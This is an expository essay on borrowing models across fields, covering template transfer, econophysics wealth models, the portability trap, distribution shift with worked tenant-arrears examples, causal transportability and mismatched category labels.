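# Using AI models outside the domain they were built for: how transfers to social and strategic settings fail, and how to test them first

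## What is carried over when a model is borrowed

Researchers, companies and governments often take a model built for one field and use it in another. Physicists have applied the mathematics of gases to the distribution of wealth. Linguists have traced the spread of languages with a method biologists designed for tracing viruses, and police forces have used earthquake equations to forecast burglary. A model here can be an equation, an algorithm, a program fitted to data or a scheme for classifying cases. Some of these transfers have founded new lines of research, while others have produced precise numbers about things the model did not describe. The mathematics alone rarely shows which has happened, because it can be identical in both cases.

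In 1872 Ludwig Boltzmann modelled a gas as a large number of hard spheres that collide two at a time and exchange energy. In 2000 the physicists Adrian Drăgulescu and Victor Yakovenko applied nearly the same reasoning to people who trade. In their rule, as *Models on the Move* (Bradley and Thébault, 2019) describes it, two people meet and pool all their money, then one takes a random fraction of the pool and the other keeps the rest. After many such meetings the holdings settle into an exponential curve, with many people holding little and few holding much. Real wealth follows that curve for roughly the poorest 80 to 90 per cent of people. The richest fit a different curve, which the model reproduces once it includes saving. This is an impressive match for a rule that leaves out jobs, firms, inheritance and taxes.

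In this example, the physics of gases is the *source domain*, the field in which scientists built and tested the model. The economics of wealth is the *target domain*, the field to which they moved it, and the exchange rule is the *borrowed model*. A model's *ontology* is the set of things, properties, relations and operations that must exist in a domain for the model's symbols to refer to anything. For the gas, these are molecules, kinetic energy and collisions between pairs, which become people, money and trades in the economy. An *ontology mismatch* occurs when an element of the model has no counterpart in the target domain, or has one that differs from the original.

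In testing, a *proxy* is a recorded quantity that people use in place of the one that matters. The exchange rule describes money, but the figures that match its curve measure wealth, so wealth is serving as a proxy for money. A *baseline* is the simple predictor or current practice that a borrowed model has to beat to be worth using. An exponential curve fitted to last year's wealth figures, with no theory of collisions behind it, would be a hard baseline for the gas model to beat, since it would fit about as well.

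### Four things to borrow

"Borrowing a model" can mean reusing a mathematical form, a trained model, a category scheme or a measure of success. A researcher who borrows a mathematical form keeps the equation or algorithm and gives its symbols new meanings. The researcher also takes on the assumptions used to derive the equation, even though they aren't written down with it.

A trained model includes both a design and the numerical settings produced by fitting it to source-domain data. Those settings reflect the mix of cases in that data, the relation between inputs and outcomes that held there, and an earlier decision about which outcome to record. Reusing only the design carries over much less. *Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022) describes how the transformer, a neural network design that engineers developed for machine translation, later spread to image recognition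 and protein folding. AlphaFold, the protein-structure program, uses this design, but its makers trained it specifically to predict protein structures, so it did not inherit the statistics of language. A "foundation model", which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks, does bring its fitted settings to each new task.

When a model is borrowed, its categories still reflect the purpose they were made for. For example, a marketing firm that wants to predict purchases groups together people who buy similar things, but those people may not be alike in any way that should matter to a judge.

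A measure of success includes a judgment about how much each kind of error matters. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, compare an automated résumé screen with a criminal court. If the screen wrongly passes a weak candidate, the employer has a little extra work at the interview stage, but a good candidate who is wrongly rejected is no longer considered for the job. In the court, a false positive can keep someone locked up. A plain accuracy score counts both kinds of error equally in both settings, so anyone who reuses the score in a new field also adopts a weighting that nobody in that field chose.

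### Templates, thin and thick

Much of the philosophical work on why one equation can serve unrelated subjects starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's idea of a *template*, a mathematical form that people can reuse across fields by giving its symbols new meanings. His *Knowledge Transfer Across Scientific Disciplines* (2019) distinguishes two kinds. A theoretical template belongs to a theory about some subject. For example, the force in Newton's second law can be gravity or the pull of a spring, but it must be a physical force. A formal template has only a mathematical interpretation. If researchers derive a template rather than treat it as a fundamental law, it rests on *construction assumptions*, the explicit statements from which the mathematics follows. A derived theoretical template also has a *correction set*, a partly unwritten list of ways to repair the assumptions known to be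 false.

His main example is a pair of equations that Vito Volterra derived to explain why predatory fish had increased in the Adriatic when the First World War curtailed fishing:

dx/dt = (a − by)x

dy/dt = (−c + dx)y

The Lotka-Volterra equations follow from four assumptions about two quantities, x and y. Left alone, x grows and y shrinks, each in proportion to its own size. The presence of y lowers the growth rate of x in proportion to y, and the presence of x slows the decline of y in proportion to x. These assumptions don't require x and y to be fish populations. In 1967 the economist Richard Goodwin used equations of the same form with x as the employment rate and y as labour's share of national income. High employment raises wages and so labour's share, which cuts profits and investment. Employment then falls, and the cycle starts again. Goodwin rebuilt the equations from economic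 assumptions, and his coefficients depend on further economic variables, whereas Volterra's are constants. Humphreys therefore does not count the case as a template transfer. In his view, Goodwin borrowed know-how about solving and approximating such equations.

Humphreys concludes that all the empirical content in an application of a formal template lies in the *mapping*, the statement of what each symbol stands for. For example, the nodes and links of a network template could be mapped to journal articles and citations, or to people and meetings. The two applications predict different things from the same template, so the difference must come from the mappings. Without a mapping, the template is only mathematics and predicts nothing about articles or people. If this is right, an equation's success in one field is no evidence that it will work in another. That evidence has to come from checking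 that the construction assumptions hold in the target domain.

Researchers sometimes test whether a borrowed model's assumptions hold in the new domain. One well-known template generates networks by "preferential attachment", in which each new node links to an existing node with a probability proportional to the links that node already has. This produces a power law, in which a few nodes have very many links. Humphreys cites a test on more than a million citations in the journal *Physical Review*, which confirmed the assumption for papers with up to a hundred citations. He finds no conclusive evidence for it on the World Wide Web, a standard example of the same template. Other processes also produce power laws, so a matching curve does not show that preferential attachment is at work. Similarly, other processes can produce the exponential curve of the gas model, so matching that curve does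 not confirm the model's assumptions.

Knuuttila and Loettgers (2023), in *Model templates*, doubt that mathematics alone could explain why scientists choose one equation over another. They propose a richer notion, the *model template*, which has five parts: a mathematical structure, an ontology, typical properties and behaviours, central concepts, and the standard questions that people use it to answer. Their main example is a model of spin glasses, magnetic alloys in which neighbouring atoms pull one another in conflicting directions. Each atom is a variable with the value +1 or −1, and the conflicts give the system a huge number of states in which it can come to rest. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield reinterpreted the atoms as neurons that either fire or stay silent, and the resting states as stored memories. "Phase transition" came to mean the point at which the network can no longer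 recognise a stored pattern, and "temperature", which took more work to reinterpret, came to mean noise.

Such a template assumes little about the things it describes, but those assumptions can still fail to fit a new system. In spin models, physical distance determines which elements interact. Réka Albert and Albert-László Barabási, who developed the preferential-attachment template, pointed out that these models therefore don't apply to systems in which distance is irrelevant, such as the web. Knuuttila and Loettgers describe Hopfield's later attempt to apply neural network models to earthquakes as "not so fruitful".

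Humphreys's account supplies the better test, since construction assumptions can be checked. Knuuttila and Loettgers's account explains more of why people skip the test, because a template brings a vocabulary and a set of questions that make the new field seem to fit already. They report that Humphreys came to treat model templates as what is transferred. In *Model Transfer in Science*, a survey of the debate, Herfeld doubts that any single notion of template will cover every case. That seems right, because a probability distribution and a theory of magnets behave so differently when moved to a new field.

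British life insurance shows how much a borrowed model's assumptions can change a field. In *Model migration and rough edges*, van der Heide (2019) used 43 interviews and a large body of documents to trace how insurers took up models from finance theory and investment banking. Actuaries had valued an insurer's future payments by combining past statistics with prudent judgement about how likely each outcome was. The banks' models assume that two assets with the same payments must have the same price, because traders would otherwise buy the cheaper one and sell the other until the gap closed. Value then comes from market prices, and in principle nobody has to forecast anything. By the end of the 2000s, market prices had replaced actuaries' judgement as the main basis for valuing insurers' liabilities. Van der Heide argues that this change helped turn some of the largest insurers into asset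 managers.

### Imperialism and migration

Bradley and Thébault divide borrowings by the kind of justification they need. In *imperialism*, a term they take from earlier writers and use without disapproval, the borrower extends a model to a new domain on the claim that the same kind of thing happens there. Geographical economics, for example, explains cities by having firms weigh the cost of transporting goods against the cost of competing for workers, which under some conditions leads them to cluster. The people in the model are ordinary economic agents, so the original justification must also apply to them. Critics reply that people also settle near one another for reasons that anthropologists and sociologists study. In *migration*, the borrower makes no such claim. Nobody in econophysics (the physicists' study of economies) thinks that people and molecules share a nature. The symbols get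 a new meaning, so every idealisation must be justified again, which Bradley and Thébault call *re-sanctioning*.

The exchange rule shows both. Let two parties hold m and n before they meet, and let ε be a random number between 0 and 1. Afterwards they hold

m′ = ε(m + n)

n′ = (1 − ε)(m + n)

Each exchange leaves the two parties' combined holdings unchanged. If every split is equally likely and the two parties' holdings are independent, then in equilibrium pairs move from holdings (m, n) to (m′, n′) as often as they move back. That requires P(m)P(n) = P(m′)P(n′) whenever m + n = m′ + n′, where P is the share of the population with a given holding. Only an exponential curve satisfies this, so P(m) is proportional to e^(−m/T), where T is the average holding. T corresponds to temperature in the gas.

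Interpreting m as money instead of energy is migration. In many papers in the same literature, m stands for wealth. Moving from money to wealth looks more like imperialism, because it treats wealth as the same kind of thing as money and relies on whatever justified the rule for money. Bradley and Thébault do not discuss this step in those terms.

| Idealisation | In a gas | If m is money | If m is wealth |
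|---|---|---|---|
| Only two parties interact at a time | At ordinary densities, two-molecule collisions dominate | Larger deals might break down into a series of two-party payments | The same argument would have to work |
| The total never changes | Collisions conserve energy | Ordinary people cannot create money, but central banks can | Production and price changes alter the total |
| No holding falls below zero | Kinetic energy cannot be negative | True only where nobody can go into debt | True only where nobody owes more than they own |

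The column for money comes partly from the physics review *Colloquium* (2009), which argues for conservation on the grounds that people can grow apples on trees but not money. *Monetary economics from econophysics perspective* (2016) uses the same point to criticise other econophysicists. The mathematics for money and for wealth is identical, but wealth changes between transactions and the models leave that out, so calling the modelled quantity "wealth" is misleading. Economists have been harsher, and *Piketty's second fundamental law of capitalism as an emergent property* (2019) reports that one critic called the conservation assumption "silly". It responds with a version that includes production and saving, so the total can grow. Another common complaint is that economic agents have aims and molecules do not. *Kinetic exchange models* (2013) replies that microeconomic theory can also yield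 the exchange dynamics. Both replies are attempts at re-sanctioning. The analogy that made them necessary was already attractive in 1960, when Benoit Mandelbrot, quoted in *Kinetic Exchange Models for Income and Wealth Distributions* (2007), saw a "great temptation" to treat exchanges of money like exchanges of energy between molecules.

The first row of the table matters most to Bradley and Thébault. Even the fiercest critics among economists missed it, probably because mainstream economics makes the same assumption about two-party dealings. Their oversight counts against Humphreys's view that a borrower needs to know only the target field. An expert in wealth can see at once that wealth is not conserved, but may never learn that the gas rule depended on the density of the gas.

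The transfer to languages was more successful. In 2012 a team led by Remco Bouckaert adapted the virus-tracing method to 103 Indo-European languages, replacing genetic mutations with the gain and loss of related words (*night*, *nuit*, *Nacht*). Languages also borrow words from their neighbours, as English did from French, which can distort a family tree. The team removed known borrowings from the data and ran simulations, which showed that the method stays reliable as long as borrowing is not too common. They also tested the model on the Romance languages, and it placed their homeland in Rome. Paul Heggarty, a linguist who had criticised such methods, accepted this correction. It justified using the method but did not prove the conclusion that the Indo-European languages came from Anatolia, which scholars continued to dispute.

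Bradley and Thébault say that borrowers have a duty to find and defend the new idealisations, preferably in conversation with people trained in the target field, and that sceptics should withhold judgement until someone has tried. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an AI research system called BLAZE that applies a similar duty by keeping a record for each proposed transfer. The record lists the source field's assumption, its mapping to the target, the known mismatch, the evidence required and a test that would reject the idea. Experts from both fields decide, and a majority vote among the AI agents cannot override a disagreement between the experts. BLAZE's developers do not yet claim that this makes transfers reliable in general.

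### Why people borrow anyway

The first reason to borrow a model is that it saves work. Few equations are tractable, and Humphreys argued in earlier work that science would be vastly harder if each phenomenon needed its own mathematical expression. Anyone who adopts a known template also gets solution methods and knowledge of its pitfalls built up over decades. Shared tools also help people talk across fields. Fishman and Hancox-Li, who are otherwise wary of the trend, grant that vision researchers can now read papers on language and take techniques from them.

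Some transfers have succeeded. Hopfield's network was formative for the field of neural networks. Yoshiki Kuramoto regarded his 1975 model of coupled oscillators mainly as a mathematical exercise, but researchers have since applied it to arrays of lasers, power grids and irregular heartbeats, though only where its restrictive conditions hold. By 2022 transformers led the main benchmarks in image classification and speech recognition as well as in most language tasks. The transfer to vision clearly worked, although Fishman and Hancox-Li attribute part of the transformers' lead there to engineering refinements that make older network designs competitive again.

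Herfeld notes that philosophers have mostly studied successful transfers, so the familiar examples are little help in judging how likely a new one is to work. In nearly all of those successes, only the model's form was carried over, and people who knew the target field rebuilt the rest or engineers trained a new model on target-domain data. *Model Transfer as a Case of Interdisciplinary Research in Science* (Herfeld and Peruzzi, 2026) makes modification central to its account and sketches a taxonomy of the ways researchers alter a model to fit its new domain. The success of rebuilt models is therefore weak evidence that a finished model will work in a new domain unchanged.

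### The portability trap

The best-known name for careless borrowing is the *portability trap*, Selbst and colleagues' term for failing to understand that an algorithm designed for one social setting may mislead or do harm in another. They trace it to habits that serve programmers well elsewhere. Programmers learn to write modular code, which hides the details of its surroundings so that others can reuse it. Machine learning goes further and groups problems by the form of the task. It treats predicting who will reoffend, who will default on a loan and who will be a bad employee as "binary classification", so a better classifier looks like progress on all three. The standard software libraries encourage this view because they take in a table of data and return a prediction, with no step for checking where the data came from.

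Some fairness researchers fell into the same habit. They defined fairness as a module that could be attached to any classifier, and one well-regarded paper described a "fair wrapper" for whatever model a user might have. Selbst and colleagues argue that a designer who models how the courts or employers in a particular setting behave, and chooses assumptions that hold there, ends up with a system that is not portable. Even two court districts may differ too much to share a system. Methods for adapting a model to new data help only to a degree. They represent a change of setting as a shift in the joint distribution of inputs and labels, and that distribution leaves out much of what differs between a hiring office and a courtroom.

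Modular code is sound for something like a sorting routine, which works the same way everywhere because its assumptions concern only the data structure. Problems arise when people extend that confidence to a model whose assumptions concern the world. Fishman and Hancox-Li think general-purpose models make this worse. If a model supposedly works in every domain, paying experts to choose its data and catch its errors can seem unnecessary.

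Borrowed models fail in six main ways. The new field can have a different mix of cases or a different relation between inputs and outcome. A label can keep its name while its meaning changes, as when arrest records are used to measure crime. An operation in the model can lack a counterpart in the new field. For example, anyone who applies DNA sequence alignment to careers has to say what inserting a year into a life would mean. The targets can react, since people, unlike molecules, may learn of a prediction and change what they do. The consequences of error can change, so that a mistake that once wasted an hour of an employer's time now keeps someone in jail. Finally, the rules can stop holding, because a program trained on a board game relies on rules that no player can change, while a government at war can break the rules or write new ones.

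## When the statistics change: distribution shift

A borrowed model can fail even when everything it refers to exists in the target domain, with the same inputs and the same outcome to predict. Let X stand for the inputs, which statisticians call covariates, and Y for the outcome. The probability of any combination of the two splits into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y | X)

P(X) describes the mix of cases, and P(Y | X) describes how likely each outcome is for a case with given inputs. A *distribution shift* is any difference in P(X, Y) between the data a model was built on and the data it is applied to.

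Under *covariate shift* only P(X) changes. If a city takes an employment model built on data from around a college campus and applies it to all residents, far more of the people it covers will be older, but a person of a given age and schooling may be just as likely to have a job. Under *conditional shift*, which machine-learning papers often call concept shift, P(Y | X) changes. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) gives the example of food stamps. American states apply different eligibility rules, so two identical households on either side of a state line can have different chances of receiving them.

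The joint probability can also be written as P(Y) P(X | Y). In *label shift*, P(Y), the overall frequency of the outcome, changes, but P(X | Y) does not, so cases with a given outcome look the same as before. For example, a tax office might move its fraud model to a region where false returns are twice as common but look the same. P(Y | X) changes here too, but the office can compute the new value if it knows the new base rate. If fraud rises from 1 to 2 per cent of returns, a return that had a 10 per cent chance of being false now has a chance of about 18 per cent.

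In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) expect almost every real shift to be an unknown mixture of all three types.

### A worked example

Suppose a housing association uses a model to predict which tenants will fall behind on rent. The model has one input, x, which is 1 for tenants with irregular earnings and 0 for everyone else. It predicts a probability of 0.2 when x = 0 and 0.6 when x = 1. Both figures are correct in the source domain, where half the tenants have x = 1.

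The *Brier error* is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, with 1 for arrears and 0 for none. For a group with true rate r and prediction p, it works out as

r(1 − r) + (p − r)²

The r(1 − r) term is uncertainty that no model with this input could remove, and the (p − r)² term is the model's own error. In the source domain p equals r, so the second term is zero and the total error is half of 0.16 plus half of 0.24, or 0.20.

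| | Share with x = 1 | True rate at x = 1 | Brier error | Part due to wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 50% | 0.6 | 0.200 | 0 |
| Target, new mix only | 80% | 0.6 | 0.224 | 0 |
| Target, new mix and new relation | 80% | 0.4 | 0.256 | 0.032 |

The rise from 0.200 to 0.224 occurs because more of the tenants now have outcomes that are hard to predict. The model is still as good as any model with this input could be. The further rise to 0.256 comes from a wrong model, and correcting the prediction to 0.4 would remove it.

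The association can't tell the two targets apart by looking at its tenants, because in both targets 80 per cent of tenants have x = 1 and the model's predictions are identical. It needs outcomes from the target domain to tell which one it is dealing with.

### What reweighting can repair

The standard remedy for covariate shift is to weight each source case by q(x)/p(x), the frequency of such cases in the target divided by their frequency in the source. In the example, tenants with x = 1 get a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and the others get 0.4. Averaging the source errors with these weights forecasts a target error of 0.224 without using any target outcomes. This method assumes that P(Y | X) is the same in both domains and that every kind of target case also occurs in the source. If the true rate at x = 1 has fallen to 0.4 in the target, the calculation still gives 0.224, but the real error is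 0.256.

Developers can also use the weights to retrain a model. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) describes an employment model trained on American census data in which people aged 25 or under were over-represented. The model was 69 per cent accurate on the general population, and retraining it on reweighted data raised that to 80 per cent. In another version, the training data contained nobody over 25, so there were no older people to give more weight to. That model was 66 per cent accurate, and adding data from all ages raised that to 73 per cent.

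How people entered the source data also matters. *INCONVENIENT* (Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier theory, under which weighting can correct a sample if selection into it depended on X alone. If selection depended on Y, or on how X and Y are related, the biased sample alone is not enough to recover the true relation between X and Y. A survey that recruits tenants through a debt-advice line has this problem, because falling behind on rent brings people into the survey.

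Their benchmark deliberately reproduces this damage. They drew about 15,500 training samples from 200 datasets, choosing real cases so that a feature's effect appeared stronger, weaker or reversed, and then tested models on the original population. They tuned each model on data held back from the same distorted sample, as a practitioner would have to. They discarded samples that did little harm, so the benchmark consists of hard cases and cannot be used to estimate how often such distortion occurs.

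### Splitting a loss of accuracy into its causes

When a model does worse in a target domain, the right remedy depends on which kind of shift is responsible. Cai and colleagues devised a decomposition to find out. Let R_P(x) be the model's average error on source cases with inputs x, and R_Q(x) its average error on target cases with the same inputs. The two are comparable only for inputs that occur in both domains. The method therefore uses a *shared distribution* S, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both:

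s(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

The total change in error is the sum of three differences. E_P, E_Q and E_S below stand for averages over the source mix, the target mix and the shared mix, respectively.

| Difference | What it measures | Likely remedy | Tenant example |
|---|---|---|---|
| E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P] | More of the harder cases that the source also contains | Reweight the source data | 0.015 |
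| E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P] | A changed relation between inputs and outcome | Collect target outcomes or add inputs | 0.027 |
| E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q] | Target cases that were rare or absent in the source | Collect data on those cases | 0.014 |

The tenants' total rise is 0.056 however one divides it. If one changes the mix first and then the relation, as in the worked example, the relation accounts for 0.032 of the rise, compared with 0.027 here. The shares depend on which mix of cases one uses for the comparison, so they are better read as a diagnosis than as exact quantities. Cai and colleagues warn that the division between the two terms for the mix can be somewhat arbitrary.

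To estimate S, the method pools the inputs from both domains and trains a classifier to guess which domain each case came from. Cases the classifier can't assign to either domain count as shared. The method needs some outcomes from the target domain, but fewer than training a new model would.

In their main example, a model trained in West Virginia predicts whether people in Maryland have jobs. The researchers left educational attainment out of the data. Marylanders tend to have more education, and education affects employment, so people who looked identical on the remaining variables had different chances of having a job in the two states. Accuracy fell from 70 per cent in West Virginia to 61 per cent in Maryland. In the decomposition, a substantial part of the loss came from a change in the relation between the remaining variables and employment. When the researchers added education and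 retrained the model, still only on West Virginians, its accuracy in Maryland was 70 per cent. The researchers knew education was missing because they had removed it. A real analyst would learn from the decomposition that the relation had changed, and would then need to know enough about employment to think of education.

The same method explained why a popular repair failed on a task of classifying land use in satellite images. The training images were from before 2013, and the target images were from 2016 onwards. The repair adjusts a network's internal features until training and target images are hard to tell apart. This reduced the part of the accuracy drop caused by the changed mix of images, but the relation between the features and the right answer then differed more between the two periods. Overall accuracy was no better than with ordinary training.

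The decomposition is least informative about target cases with no source counterpart. R_P(x) doesn't exist for them, so we can't tell whether the model fails because such cases are inherently harder or because a different relation holds for them. This matters most when distant fields have few cases in common, because S then covers very little and the decomposition mostly shows that the target is unfamiliar.

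### How often the relation changes

Much research on robust models deals with covariate shift. Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), tested whether real data justify that emphasis. They ran 22 methods in more than 86,000 configurations on five datasets of American census records and traffic measurements, moving models between states, cities and years. They applied Cai and colleagues' decomposition to 169 source-target pairs in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. In 87.2 per cent of these pairs, conditional shift accounted for over half of the drop (the paper's introduction gives 80 per cent). The table shows seven of their settings. Its last column gives R², the share of the variation in target accuracy across methods that source accuracy accounts for.

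| Data and move | Accuracy lost (points) | Share from conditional shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Change of address, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Road accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
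| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, younger to older Californians (constructed) | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Where conditional shift dominates, a good score in the source domain is a poor guide to performance in the target domain, and for road accidents it is almost no guide at all. The percentages come from pairs of domains with large losses, so they don't describe every transfer. On several standard datasets, a model fitted to the largest demographic group lost little performance on the smallest. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, revised 2025), an extended version of the study with eight datasets and 45 methods, again found that conditional shift was the most common kind. It also found that methods designed for robustness did no better than ordinary ones.

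The TableShift benchmark is more reassuring about model choice, because models with higher source accuracy tended to have higher target accuracy (correlation 0.81). Gardner and colleagues compared 19 methods on 15 prediction tasks, chosen because performance measurably dropped under shift. When the region changed, a well-tuned standard model lost 1.3 points of accuracy on income, 2.4 on food stamps and 2.6 on voting. Accuracy fell by 34.5 points when a model that predicted whether pupils would answer their next question correctly was used in new schools. No method consistently beat the standard ones, and those that narrowed the gap between source and target accuracy also lowered source accuracy.

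Pooling tasks probably explains part of the disagreement over source accuracy. TableShift's correlation covers all 15 tasks, and a task that is easy in one place tends to be easy in another. Liu and colleagues looked at one move at a time, which is closer to the situation of someone choosing a model for a particular use. The small regional losses in TableShift may also reflect training data that already spanned several regions. Losses in TableShift were larger when the outcome's overall frequency changed more. This is compatible with widespread conditional shift, because a change in the relation between inputs and outcome usually changes that frequency too.

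The problem persists in newer models. Tabular foundation models are trained in advance on many datasets and can make predictions for a new table without retraining. The *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested nine of them and found the same kind of link between source and target performance as in older models. *Beyond IID* (2026) compared three of them with eight older methods on 142 datasets. The foundation models did best when the test cases were a random sample of the same data, but they did worse than older methods when the test cases came, as a borrowed model's do, from groups absent from training, such as a new country or hospital.

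A model's fairness can also fail to transfer. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) uses American census data to show that an income classifier trained on a state's 2014 records can be less accurate and less fair on 2018 records. Covariate shift alone can make a model less fair. Suppose the housing association offers debt advice to every tenant with irregular earnings (x = 1), and half of each of two ethnic groups qualifies. If irregular earnings spread to 80 per cent of one group, the model selects 80 per cent of that group and 50 per cent of the other, even though all its predictions are still correct.

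### Missing variables

Liu and colleagues suspect that conditional shift is common in social data because so much is missing from the table. A photograph usually contains what a person needs to label it, but a census record leaves out much of what determines someone's income. Call the missing variable U. Then

P(Y | x) = Σ_u P(Y | x, u) P(u | x)

The relation on the left can change even if P(Y | x, u) is the same everywhere. Suppose that in every state, 80 per cent of graduates and 60 per cent of non-graduates of a certain age have jobs. The employment rate for that age group is then 65 per cent in a state where a quarter of them are graduates, and 70 per cent in a state where half are. For a model that has data on age but not education, the relation between age and employment would differ between the two states.

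Reddy and colleagues base a general explanation on *hidden confounders*, unrecorded variables that affect both the inputs and the outcome. In one of their simulations, the outcome Y rises with the input X within every environment, but a hidden variable differs between environments. A model fitted to the pooled data predicts that Y falls as X rises, an instance of Simpson's paradox. Several methods designed to find relations that hold in every environment make a similar mistake. Adding a variable that carries information about the hidden one improves the predictions.

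This also makes sense of a puzzling result. An earlier study of 16 datasets by Nastl and Hardt found that models given every available variable transferred better than models restricted to plausible causes of the outcome. Reddy and colleagues argue that the extra variables stand in for missing ones. Their argument supports collecting more inputs, but "confounding" doesn't cover the whole problem. For example, a state's eligibility rules change who receives food stamps, whether or not they affect any recorded feature of a household.

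A few labelled cases from the new setting can partly compensate for distribution shift. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, studied 7,650 transfers of models from one American state to another. They wrote census records as text, converted the text to numbers with a language model, and trained a small network on the result. Adjusting that network with 32 labelled cases from the target state improved a measure of performance at predicting public health insurance coverage by 1.2 points on average. The gain was 5.4 points in the 500 transfers where the relationship between the inputs and the outcome changed most.

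### Estimating the hidden shift from the visible one

An organisation often has inputs from the target domain long before it has outcomes. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) examined how much can be learned from those inputs. They used two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same social-science experiments, giving 680 studies at 65 sites on 25 hypotheses. For each pair of sites, they used one site's data to calculate a range that should contain the other's result. The ranges were unreliable even after they adjusted for age, gender, education, income and political ideology, so covariate shift did not explain the differences between sites. The paper also cites a study of welfare-to-work experiments in which covariate shift explained less than 10 per cent of the differences.

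But the size of the covariate shift was still useful, because the conditional shift was often smaller on a standardised scale. Ranges that used the covariate shift as an upper limit on the conditional shift were reliable, and much narrower than worst-case ranges. The researchers explain this with a model in which populations differ because of many small, random influences on both recorded and unrecorded variables. *TabMF* (2026) provides similar evidence. It represents each dataset as a list of numbers, and the distance between source and target had a rank correlation of about 0.93 with the loss of accuracy on nine TableShift tasks, though that is a small sample.

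Jin and colleagues limit their finding to settings where experimenters try to keep everything the same. Their counterexample is a pair of studies, one that recruits students and another that recruits only middle-aged people. A transfer to another field is even less like a careful replication, because the person borrowing the model changes the setting on purpose. A small visible shift would then be weak evidence that the hidden shift is also small.

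Automatic monitoring has the same limitation. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) describes an alarm for tabular foundation models that needs no outcomes from the target setting. It briefly retrains the model's final stage to change its predictions on a new batch of cases while staying correct on a set of labelled source cases. If the batch resembles the source, these two aims conflict. If it doesn't, the model can satisfy both, and the alarm goes off. On 14 datasets, the alarm matched or beat 15 alternatives at detecting harmful shifts, and it raised fewer false alarms over harmless ones. The paper's proof that the alarm works covers only very severe shifts, and none of the ten datasets checked met the proof's condition. In the tenant example, no alarm that works without target outcomes could distinguish a true rate of 0.6 from one of 0.4, because the inputs are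 the same in both cases.

### Moving the effect of an action

Organisations also transfer findings about what happens when they intervene, such as the effect of a treatment in a trial. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, work out when this is legitimate, a property they call *transportability*. In their example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know the effect in New York, where people are older on average. They write P(y | do(x)) for the probability of outcome y when someone sets the treatment to x, as opposed to merely observing who takes it. With z for age and an asterisk for New York, the formula is

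P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z)

Weighting the trial's result for each age group by that group's share of New York's population gives the average effect in New York. Suppose the treatment raises the recovery rate by 10 points in younger people and by 2 points in older people. If 70 per cent of Los Angeles residents are younger, the average effect there is 7.6 points. If only 40 per cent of New Yorkers are younger, the average effect in New York is 5.2 points.

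The derivation starts from an identity that holds in any population:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P\*(y | do(x), z) P\*(z | do(x))

Replacing P\*(y | do(x), z) with the Los Angeles figure requires that people of the same age respond to the treatment the same way in both cities. Replacing P\*(z | do(x)) with P\*(z) requires that the treatment not change z, which is a safe assumption for age but not for blood pressure.

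Pearl and Bareinboim make such assumptions explicit with a *selection diagram*, which shows the causes and effects that both populations share, with a marker pointing at each variable whose mechanism may differ between them. The formula holds when the cities differ only in age distribution and no marker points at the outcome. More generally, an effect is transportable if researchers can use the rules of causal algebra to rewrite it so that the markers appear only in quantities they can observe in the target without an experiment. If every variable has a marker, the trial doesn't help, and researchers must work out the effect from the target's own data.

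The data alone can't determine where the markers belong. Suppose the studies recorded language proficiency instead of age, and proficiency differs between the two cities. New Yorkers may be the same age as Angelenos but acquire language skills earlier. In that case the Los Angeles result applies unchanged, because language proficiency doesn't affect the response to treatment. But the difference in proficiency may instead reflect a difference in age, and then the result needs adjusting. The same data fit both explanations, so choosing between them requires knowing how language proficiency relates to age in each city.

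All these methods assume that X and Y mean the same thing in both domains. The ratio q(x)/p(x) compares how often the same kind of case occurs in two places, and a selection diagram gives both populations the same variables. The ratio is undefined for a molecule's energy and a trader's money, because they are not values of one variable. The assumption is harder to check when both datasets use the same name for a variable. Software will compute a weight for any two columns headed "offence", even if one police force recorded arrests and the other recorded reports from victims.

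## Labels that share a name but measure different things

The simplest kind of ontology mismatch occurs when a category keeps its name in a new domain but its boundary or meaning changes, as when two police forces record different things as an "offence". Computer scientists who combine databases have worked for decades on *ontology matching*, the problem of finding which categories in different schemes correspond to each other.

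### How categories fail to line up

*An Analysis of Ontology Mismatches* (Visser, Jones and colleagues, 1997) compares two schemes for student records, designed independently at Cardiff and Liverpool universities for the same purpose. Cardiff's "passed" covered every student who got through the year. Liverpool used "passed" for students who had met the formal requirements and "deemed" for those it treated as having passed, for instance after an illness. A program can convert Liverpool's records to Cardiff's scheme by merging the two labels, but it can't convert Cardiff's records to Liverpool's scheme because Cardiff never recorded the difference.

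A borrowed model's predictions can also mislead when its label covers a broader category. Suppose 90 per cent of students meet the requirements and the university lets another 4 per cent through. An accurate model from Cardiff, where "passed" includes both groups, would predict a pass rate of 94 per cent. Liverpool counts only the first group as "passed", so it would record a rate of 90 per cent and conclude that the model was too optimistic.

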